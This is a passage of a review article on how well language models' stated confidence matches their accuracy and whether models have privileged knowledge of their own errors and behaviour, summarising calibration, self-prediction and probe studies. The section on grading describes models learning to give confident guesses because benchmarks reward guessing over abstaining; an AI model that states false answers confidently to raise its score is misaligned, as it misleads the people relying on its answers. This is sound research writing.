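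*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was often too high and depended on the prompt. Models have since become far more accurate, and many now reason before they answer. Most recent studies rely on stated confidence.

### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, with a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science questions and school reading tests, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

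The logic result is less secure than the others. Michael and colleagues kept only questions for which every model gave a scorable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

The 9-point gap also depends on how the researchers asked for confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they asked models for a probability for every option and rescaled any set that didn't add up to 100%, so the total could never exceed 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead had models rate each option separately. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the four ratings added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. Even when the options came from the user, the total was between 135% and 243%.

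Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the real chance was 92.0%.

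The reasoning models did much better than the chat models:

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and real chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The slope measures how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was about the same on easy and hard questions, averaging 80%.

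### Does this pattern show weak self-knowledge?

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation psychologists have proposed for people, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

Purely random errors in confidence would cancel out in the average, but a sensible judge with unreliable evidence stays closer to the overall success rate than the evidence alone would suggest. Suppose a model adds up 800 tables and gets 90% of the 400 easy ones and 50% of the 400 hard ones right, or 70% overall. If it can correctly tell whether a table is easy or hard only three times out of four, the best it can do is state 80% confidence when a table seems easy and 60% when it seems hard.

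| | Seems easy (states 80%) | Seems hard (states 60%) | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy tables | 300 | 100 | 75% | 90% |
| 400 hard tables | 100 | 300 | 65% | 50% |
| Accuracy at that confidence | 80% | 60% | | |

This model is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, as are 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. Yet it is 15 points overconfident on hard tables and 15 points underconfident on easy ones. The hard-easy effect therefore shows only that a model has incomplete information about difficulty. It isn't evidence that the model is biased or judges itself poorly.

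Noise can't explain everything in the LifeEval results. In the example, confidence and accuracy both average 70%, but the chat models' confidence was about 14 points above their real chance of success, so they were also biased upwards. The reasoning models' average confidence was within a point of their real chance of success, and noise could account for the small slope that remained. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. A tester can distinguish noise from a lack of response to difficulty by asking the same questions many times. Averaging the reports will bring out differences between easy and hard questions if the reports are noisy, but not if the model gives nearly the same figure every time.

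LifeEval also provides little evidence about self-knowledge, whatever causes the slope. The uncertainty comes from how much human lifespans vary, and each question includes the person's sex and age and the permitted error. A model that has learned the life tables can calculate the right confidence without assessing its own abilities.

Some internal signals reflect more than the difficulty of the question. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (July 2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B simple perceptual tasks, such as judging differences in size. Among trials of similar difficulty, the model was more often right when it gave its chosen answer a higher probability. That probability is a measure of first-order confidence, which the model never had to state.

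Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, see a different human bias in their results, the tendency of the least competent people to overrate themselves most. They tested four models, but their case depends on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which had 95.7% confidence and 23.3% accuracy. Kimi K2 scored only 6.6% on a four-option test where guessing would give 25%, so the scoring was probably at fault. Two of the standard deviations reported for confidence are also impossibly large for a 0–100 scale. Among the other three models, the most accurate wasn't the best calibrated.

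### Future events

A model may be well calibrated on old questions because it has memorised the answers. Nel (2025) avoided this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* by using events that happened after the models' training data ended. The test, KalshiBench, has 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled in October and November 2025. Nel told the models in the prompt to be calibrated.

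| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |

All five models were overconfident, by 4 to 16 points. Nel's headline results are more striking. GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, and extended reasoning appeared to make calibration worse.

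That comparison is probably flawed, because GPT-5.2 seems to have reported confidence in its own answer. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", even from a model that had answered "no", so the scoring would have treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, although 60% of the events didn't happen. Nel's results also conflict with each other. One table shows GPT-5.2 right only 33.7% of the time at 90% confidence or more, while another shows it wrong 27.7% of the time above 90%. If the second is correct, the gap at high confidence is about 24 points instead of 62. DeepSeek-V3.2's results show signs of similar problems. Nel's finding that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a constant forecast of 40% is unreliable for the same reasons.

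### Predicting success on a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

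In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the model saw the result of each contract it accepted. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Sonnet had not become better at picking out the tasks it could do, so its profit came from greater caution.

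The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. They accepted too many contracts because those probabilities were too high.

Barkan and colleagues had ten models try to fix real software problems and estimate their chance of success after every step. Only four were clearly better at predicting success at the end than at the start, although the researchers had expected predictions to improve as a model worked through a longer task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident along the way.

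### Does reasoning improve calibration?

The reasoning models in this last experiment predicted their success no better than the other models, which seems to contradict LifeEval. One likely reason is that a model can work out LifeEval answers from known death rates but has no similar data for predicting whether its own software fix will pass the tests. Both studies also compared models that differ in more than how they reason.

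*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much two early-2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. If a model doesn't know a fact, further reasoning gives it more arguments for its guess without making the guess more likely to be right.

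Mei and colleagues also tested what they call introspection, in which a model is given its earlier reasoning in a new session and asked for a new confidence figure. Some versions also told the model to look for flaws. The method improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The model in the new session could use only the written reasoning, so a different model might have done as well.

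### Models tested in the second half of 2026

Newer models are still overconfident, although some much less than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models as agents answering questions from either clean or buried evidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026) had models judge whether text contained invented or unsupported claims.

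| Model | Task | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Questions, clean evidence | about 2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | Questions, buried evidence | about 8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions from evidence | about 16 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | Detecting invented claims | 16 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | Detecting invented claims | 18 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and more than 90% for almost all its answers, so its stated confidence gave users little help in finding wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. The gap between its confidence and accuracy was small on average but larger for some answers. With clean evidence, it stated confidence in the 80s for 20 answers, and only 13 of them (65%) were right.

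Overconfidence can depend more on the task than on the model. Among the systems that the October study calls decision models, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%. Calibration measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to calibration on another.

Confidence can also fail to identify errors. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), six models tried to recognise a teenager's writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, which were more confident when they were wrong. First-order confidence would produce a negative correlation if the same misleading cue in the writing led a model to the wrong answer and made it confident.

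*Wrong and More Confident* (July 2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam correctly rated the very hardest problems as hard. For the other problems, their difficulty ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded.

The result was better in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each a probability of success, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its probabilities distinguished the conjectures it settled from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.714. The design excluded problems the model thought it would probably fail, which are often the easiest failures to predict.

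### How the order can be right when the numbers are wrong

As the scores for 100 answers showed, stated confidence can be too high and still rank answers well. A model that states 80% to 95% when its internal probabilities run from 50% to 80% can still rank the answers in the same order. If it states 90% for every answer, the ranking is lost.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" between a model's internal confidence and its user. They tested 30 open models. On eight classification tasks, they took the probability of the chosen answer as internal confidence and made three comparisons:

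- Association: whether stated and internal confidence rise and fall together from one question to the next.
- Agreement in size: how close the two figures are.
- Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

Stated and internal confidence were only weakly correlated on individual questions, with an average correlation of 0.135. The correlation was 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues first averaged the confidence scores within each combination of model, task and prompt. A chart of such averages can therefore make stated confidence look far more informative about a particular answer than it is.

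Models trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but their calibration was clearly worse, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191.

The spread of a model's stated confidence predicted these results better than its family or version did. Models with a wider spread had a higher correlation but also a larger gap between stated and internal confidence. Adding criticism, approval or even irrelevant text to the start of the prompt made models state higher confidence but weakened its link to internal confidence.

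Stated confidence can still be useful when it ranks answers imperfectly. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%. They used only one small model, and weighted voting can work even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated.

### What grading rewards

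In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame confident false answers partly on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a model gets the best average score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

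They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3), and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, the expected score for answering is 0.2 points if the model is 80% sure and −0.2 if it is 70% sure.

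The incentive account explains why models answer questions they should decline, and a second argument in the paper explains why they get some facts wrong in the first place. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts in its training text, so it has to have learned the date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions.

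Neither argument explains why stated confidence is too high. On a benchmark that scores only the answer, a model that correctly guesses "675" gets full marks even if it adds "30% sure". Such grading rewards neither honest nor exaggerated confidence, so the upward bias must have another source. Michael and colleagues suggest human feedback, since people may prefer answers that sound sure. Right-or-wrong grading also can't explain why models are underconfident on easy tests. Nor can it explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ so much, unless their developers trained them under different rules.

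Penalizing wrong answers would also work only as well as a model can estimate its chances of being right. The programming contracts were equivalent to a test with t = 0.5, because a failure lost as much as a success earned, and the models still accepted too many of them.

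## Testing whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even if it uses no information that an outsider lacks. Most models make more errors on questions about long tables and obscure people, so an outsider who sees only the question can often predict whether a model will get it right. If the outsider's predictions are as accurate as the model's own, the accuracy of the model's confidence is not evidence of introspection. Researchers therefore compare models with outsiders, and the result depends heavily on which outsider they choose and which questions they count.

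### Choosing the outsider and the questions

The simplest outsider is a question-only predictor, which doesn't see the model's answers or activations. Suppose a model has added up 1,000 sales tables. A tester trains a classifier on the tables and the record of which totals were right. If the classifier separates the tables the model gets right from those it gets wrong as well as the model's confidence does, then features of the tables, such as length and layout, are enough to explain that confidence.

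A peer model is a tougher comparison. It has a similar size, it learned from similar text, and the tester trains it on the same record. It can also judge a table by whether it could add up the numbers itself. If the first model still predicts its own errors better than the peer does, it may have private information, or it may just be a better judge of tables. To tell these apart, the tester has each model predict both its own errors and the other's. If one model is better at predicting both sets of errors, it is just the better predictor.

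Even a comparison with a peer model can hide a real advantage, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions. Someone who predicted B's results perfectly and used them as predictions about A would be right 80% of the time without any information about A. A predictor that reads A's own state and is right 75% of the time would look worse.

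| Predictions about A | All 1,000 questions | 800 with the same result | 200 with different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of B | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Predictor that reads A's own state | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On questions that only one of two models, A and B, answers correctly, a perfect predictor of B's correctness is always wrong about A's. Testers can therefore reveal information specific to A by scoring predictions on only those questions.

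However, this restriction puts the outsider at a disadvantage. B's success helps predict A's on the full set, but an outsider who relies on it on the restricted set does worse than a coin toss. The restricted comparison can show that private information exists, but it exaggerates how much that information would help on ordinary questions.

### Predicting errors from other models' records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

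Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would have done as well as either model. Such a constant prediction would score no better than chance on AUROC.

| Predictor (question only) | AUROC for Qwen's results | AUROC for Llama's results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

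Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Its lead was 0.031 on its own results and 0.006 on Llama's. Half the difference between those leads, about 0.01, is a rough estimate of how much a model benefits from predicting itself. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Differences this small could easily be noise, though they don't rule out a very small advantage.

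When the predictor also saw the answer, general knowledge mattered more than whose answer it was. Qwen judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama judged its own with 0.788. Qwen scores about five points higher on MMLU, so it could more often identify the right answer. Five smaller models without fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, and the other four models all judged Mistral 7B's answers better than Mistral 7B did.

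If a model has no special insight into its own errors, a tester may as well learn from the errors of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models and called the result a generalized correctness model. It predicted Qwen3 8B's results with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3 8B's record. It also predicted the results of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which was absent from its training data, better than a predictor trained specifically on that model (0.876 against 0.853). The generalized model had about eight times as much training data as each specialized one, which may explain part of its lead.

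Much of the predictor's skill came from general knowledge and surface cues. It did better when it saw an answer's full wording than when it saw only the chosen letter, so a model's phrasing helps to indicate whether its answer is right. The predictor was less reliable on a new kind of question. After training on MMLU, its calibration error on trivia questions was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on trivia. Recalibrating the MMLU-trained predictor with 5% of the trivia data reduced its error to 0.031.

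### Questions that only one model gets right

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that agreement between models had hidden a real advantage in comparisons like these. They used probes instead of asking the models for predictions. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question, before the model began its answer, and trained a probe to predict from those activations whether a target model would answer correctly.

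A self-probe used the target model's own activations, while an external probe used those of another model that had read the same question. The three models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each served as both target and outsider. Ashuach and colleagues also used an embedding model as a question-only predictor, since it converts text into numbers for tasks such as search and doesn't answer questions. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

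On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. In mathematics, both the peer models and the embedding model matched them. On factual questions, the self-probes were slightly ahead of the embedding model but no better than the best peer for two of the three targets. Gemma's self-probe did beat the best peer, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models, so Gemma probably just represents questions better.

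The target and outsider models had the same result on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where the two had opposite results. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions, because a probe could then have learned just to reverse the outsider's result.

On these questions, the self-probes beat the best external probes for all three models on all three factual datasets. The advantage was about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the self-probe closed:

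share closed = (self − external) ÷ (1 − external)

When Ashuach and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen3 32B as an additional outsider, the self-probe's AUROC gain over the external probe averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 across layers for the original three models. The largest average gain, for Gemma on TriviaQA, closed 6.8% of the distance between the external probe's score and a perfect 1.0. Those figures imply that the external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53, so neither was much better than guessing. Gains at the best single layer were larger, up to 0.081. Adding the larger outsider also weakened the results on Mintaka, where only Llama's advantage remained statistically significant.

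In mathematics, the self-probes had no advantage even where the models differed, and on GSM1K the external probes often did better. The GSM1K comparisons are imprecise because they use only 142 to 216 questions per pair of models, but the self-probes also had no advantage on MATH, which had more than 2,500 questions per pair.

The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues link it to memory. Whether a model has stored a fact depends on its training, so another model can't easily tell, but any competent reader can judge how hard a math problem is. This is a plausible explanation of the contrast, though the study only shows correlations.

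They also considered whether the restricted questions might favour self-probes merely by being harder. They argue that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, and that the external probes lost much more. But external probes should lose more on these questions anyway, because here the outsider's success is a misleading guide to the other model's success. That explanation still requires the outsider's activations to contain information about its own success in particular, so the result is still evidence that some information about correctness is specific to each model.

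The two studies are therefore compatible. Xiao and colleagues' result matters more to someone deciding which answers to recheck, because an outsider with a good record to learn from does as well as the model on ordinary questions. Picking out the questions that only one model gets right requires already having the answers. Ashuach and colleagues' result is about what the activations contain. The researchers found this information with probes they had trained, so the result doesn't show that a model uses it when stating its confidence.

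### Predicting one's own behaviour

The strongest evidence that models know more about themselves than outsiders do comes from their predictions of their own behaviour, which don't depend on being right about the world. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models, for example, what the second character of their output would be if they had to continue a given text. They then gave the model the text in a separate conversation and compared its output with the prediction. They also asked whether the model would choose an even number, or whether it would choose a wealth-seeking option. The model had to reply without written reasoning.

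Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets it hadn't seen in training.

"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" compares how well two models predict the first model's behaviour after both are fine-tuned on the same number and mix of examples of it. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. In another test, further fine-tuning changed one model's behaviour, and its predictions shifted to match even though it was given no new examples of predictions.

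Models were poor at predicting their own behavior when the prediction depended on a long output, such as a story, and GPT-4o struggled even to predict the third word of its reply. Training on self-prediction also didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation. To find the second character of its continuation, Llama could compute the continuation internally and read off the character, while GPT-4o has to learn from examples what Llama tends to write. If Llama does simulate itself, it has privileged access but doesn't need a process that monitors its states. Singh and colleagues raise this objection and add that fine-tuning may have created a new skill for the task instead of drawing out a general ability to introspect.

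Another objection is that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. Song and colleagues, in their study of grammar, point out that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If GPT-4o predicts Llama partly by working out what GPT-4o would write, it will do badly because the two write differently, and it would do much better at predicting a near-copy of itself. To separate self-access from similarity, a tester needs an outsider almost identical to the model. The later paper that proposed the privileged-access definition, which shares three authors with the grammar study, nevertheless accepts Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

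### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Song and colleagues studied 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. These included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers their training started from, and so could serve as outsiders to one another. None of the 21 had special training in self-prediction.

The test used pairs of sentences that differ in one small feature, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. For each pair, Song and colleagues calculated two preferences:

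direct preference = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

stated preference = ln P("1") − ln P("2")

The direct preference shows which of two sentences the model is more likely to write. The stated preference comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, with its answers averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

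Across 294 pairs, excluding those on which the models almost all agreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. More similar models matched each other better, but after Song and colleagues adjusted for similarity, a model matched itself no better than it matched other models. The models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance by both methods, so they had understood the task. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word in Wikipedia articles, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, had the same result.

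Song and colleagues acknowledge that other models, such as larger commercial ones, might succeed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the failures as those of "some (smaller) models", although Song and colleagues found the same result when they analysed only their largest models.

A more serious limit is that the grammar prompts are about English, not the model. A model could have perfect access to its own probabilities and still not use them to judge grammar, since a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. The experiment shows that models don't use privileged access when they judge grammar, but it is weaker evidence about what they could report if asked directly.

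Song and colleagues tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could report their own temperature, which Comșa and Shanahan had offered as a minimal example of introspection. They set the temperature at values from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's, and no better than chance at either. In this case, the models based their reports on the style of the sentence, which an outsider can also see.

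### Tests that don't ask for a report

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models' behavior instead of their self-descriptions, which they could have imitated from human writing. The method comes from animal studies in which an animal can skip a trial when it is unsure.

#### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes earlier questions with the teammate's results, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. Suppose the model and the teammate would each get 50 of 100 questions right. If the model could identify exactly which questions it would get right, it would answer those 50 and pass on the rest. If the teammate got half of the passed questions right, the team would score 75. Passing questions at random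 would leave the score at about 50.

Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on graduate-level science questions and general facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The main measure was the partial correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. This is the correlation that remains after accounting for surface cues such as topic, question length and human difficulty ratings. For some models, the cues also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

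The highest partial correlation was about 0.3, so correctness accounted for about 9% of the variation that the cues did not explain. Many models had a correlation above zero, but few did on all four question sets. A more sensitive measure replaced correctness with how spread out the model's probabilities had been over the possible answers. Most of the models whose probabilities were available had a significant correlation on this measure, and the best reached almost 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

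Cues of difficulty often influenced passing at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and the models sometimes misused them. Several passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted passing were associated with higher accuracy, so these features led models to pass on questions they were relatively good at.

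Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual questions. Some models tended not to pass even when their teammate had a perfect record, and this tendency was strongest in GPT-5. A low score can therefore reflect a habit of answering as well as a model's poor knowledge of its own limits.

Ackerman also tested whether a model might pass simply because no answer option has a higher next-token probability than the option to pass. Models could still succeed when their only choices were "answer" and "delegate", which makes that explanation less likely.

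However, the game's controls are all properties of the question, and Ackerman didn't compare each model with another model. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's earlier results also show which questions are hard for models in general. A better control would add a second model's uncertainty to the analysis. If that uncertainty predicted the first model's decisions equally well, the correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 would reflect shared difficulty rather than private information.

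#### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that it answered wrongly, but not what it answered. It then has to choose a different answer, which it can do reliably only by working out what it would have said.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version that said the response had been "lost in transmission", and scored each model by

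(change rate when told it was wrong − neutral change rate) ÷ (100% − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% when told it was wrong scores 0.375. A perfect score is 1. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman ruled out all three explanations on both multiple-choice sets for only three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When these models changed an answer, they tended to switch to the option they had previously ranked second. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that GPT-4.1 did this in 57% of its changes on science questions and 71% on factual questions, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

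Models changed their answers more often when they had originally been unsure. This fits poorly with the idea that they can anticipate their own answers, because a model that could do so should find it easiest to avoid the answers it was sure to give.

Ackerman's three alternatives leave out another explanation. "Your answer was incorrect" suggests that the question's most tempting option is wrong, so any capable reader could choose the next most plausible option without considering its earlier answer. A tester could check this by telling the model that someone else's answer was wrong. If the model moved away from its own first choice just as often, the game would provide no evidence of self-knowledge.

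### Labels taken from a model's own activations

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues built a test in which the correct response is a measurement of the model's activations, so success might seem to require access to them. They based the test on biofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own heart rate or brain activity and learn to control it.

Researchers gave a Llama model short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, and trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the wrong actions from the others. They gave each description one of two labels according to the strength of the probe's signal. They then showed the model a series of labeled descriptions and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, and the researchers concluded that it could monitor its own activations.

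Singh and colleagues noticed that the labels largely match whether the action is wrong. A model can therefore learn "label 1 means bad behaviour" from the examples and judge each new sentence by its meaning, as in any other classification task. To remove that shortcut, they shuffled the moral judgements before training the probe. The new probe still measured a definite pattern in the activations, but one that no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

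Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels that didn't depend on moral judgements, based on the directions along which the model's activations varied most from sentence to sentence. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. Given the same number of examples, the classifier typically matched or beat the language model. The sentence alone was enough to predict the label, and there was no sign that the model used anything more from its later activations.

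The shuffled labels don't prove that models lack access to their activations. A pattern derived from shuffled judgements is arbitrary, and a model might be able to report only patterns that matter for its ordinary tasks, just as people can report hunger but not the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons. The original result is still weak evidence for introspection, because the meaning of the sentences can explain it.

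Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which examined conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt states. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France might be given evidence that the capital is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly each answer was present in the activations, sorted the results into three levels and had models predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues compared those predictions with those of a classifier given only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome", which contain no sign of a conflict.

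| Predicting the strength of the learned answer | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common level | 42% | 42% |
| The model's own prediction | 46% | 48% |
| Classifier that sees two names | 50% | 57% |

The classifier trained on 450 examples, while the models had only 30 in their prompts, so this isn't a fair comparison of skill. It does show that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' modest success. Neither the models nor the classifiers predicted the strength of the answer in the prompt better than always choosing the most common level would.

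Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could partly shift their activations towards a target when asked. Singh and colleagues think the same shortcut explains this, since a model that has inferred the target means "bad behaviour" can shift its activations by writing about bad behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a newer study with this design, uses a criterion of "strict privileged access" inspired by Song and colleagues' definition.

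### Why passing these tests would not be enough

According to Singh and colleagues, a fair test requires a label that is hard to recover from the text but easy to recover from the model's activations. Like any test of privileged access, this assumes an outsider with limited resources.

Passing such a test would still not be enough for introspection in the strong sense, which also requires a second-order process. Singh and colleagues argue that a report about activations looks special only because the observer can't see the activations.

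Psychologists have evidence that, in people, judging an answer is partly separate from producing it. Two people can be equally accurate while one person's confidence is a much better guide to which answers are right, and interfering with certain frontal brain areas can disrupt confidence without affecting accuracy. Singh and colleagues want comparable evidence for models, such as an intervention that changes a model's reports about its answers without changing the answers.

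The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions illustrates how a model could have privileged access even if its confidence is first-order. A model's activations may contain a trace of how well it retrieved a fact, which another model can't see. If the model based its confidence on that trace, it would have privileged access. But the trace may be only the strength of the memory that produces the answer, and confidence based on that would still be first-order.

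## Testing reports by changing the model's internal state

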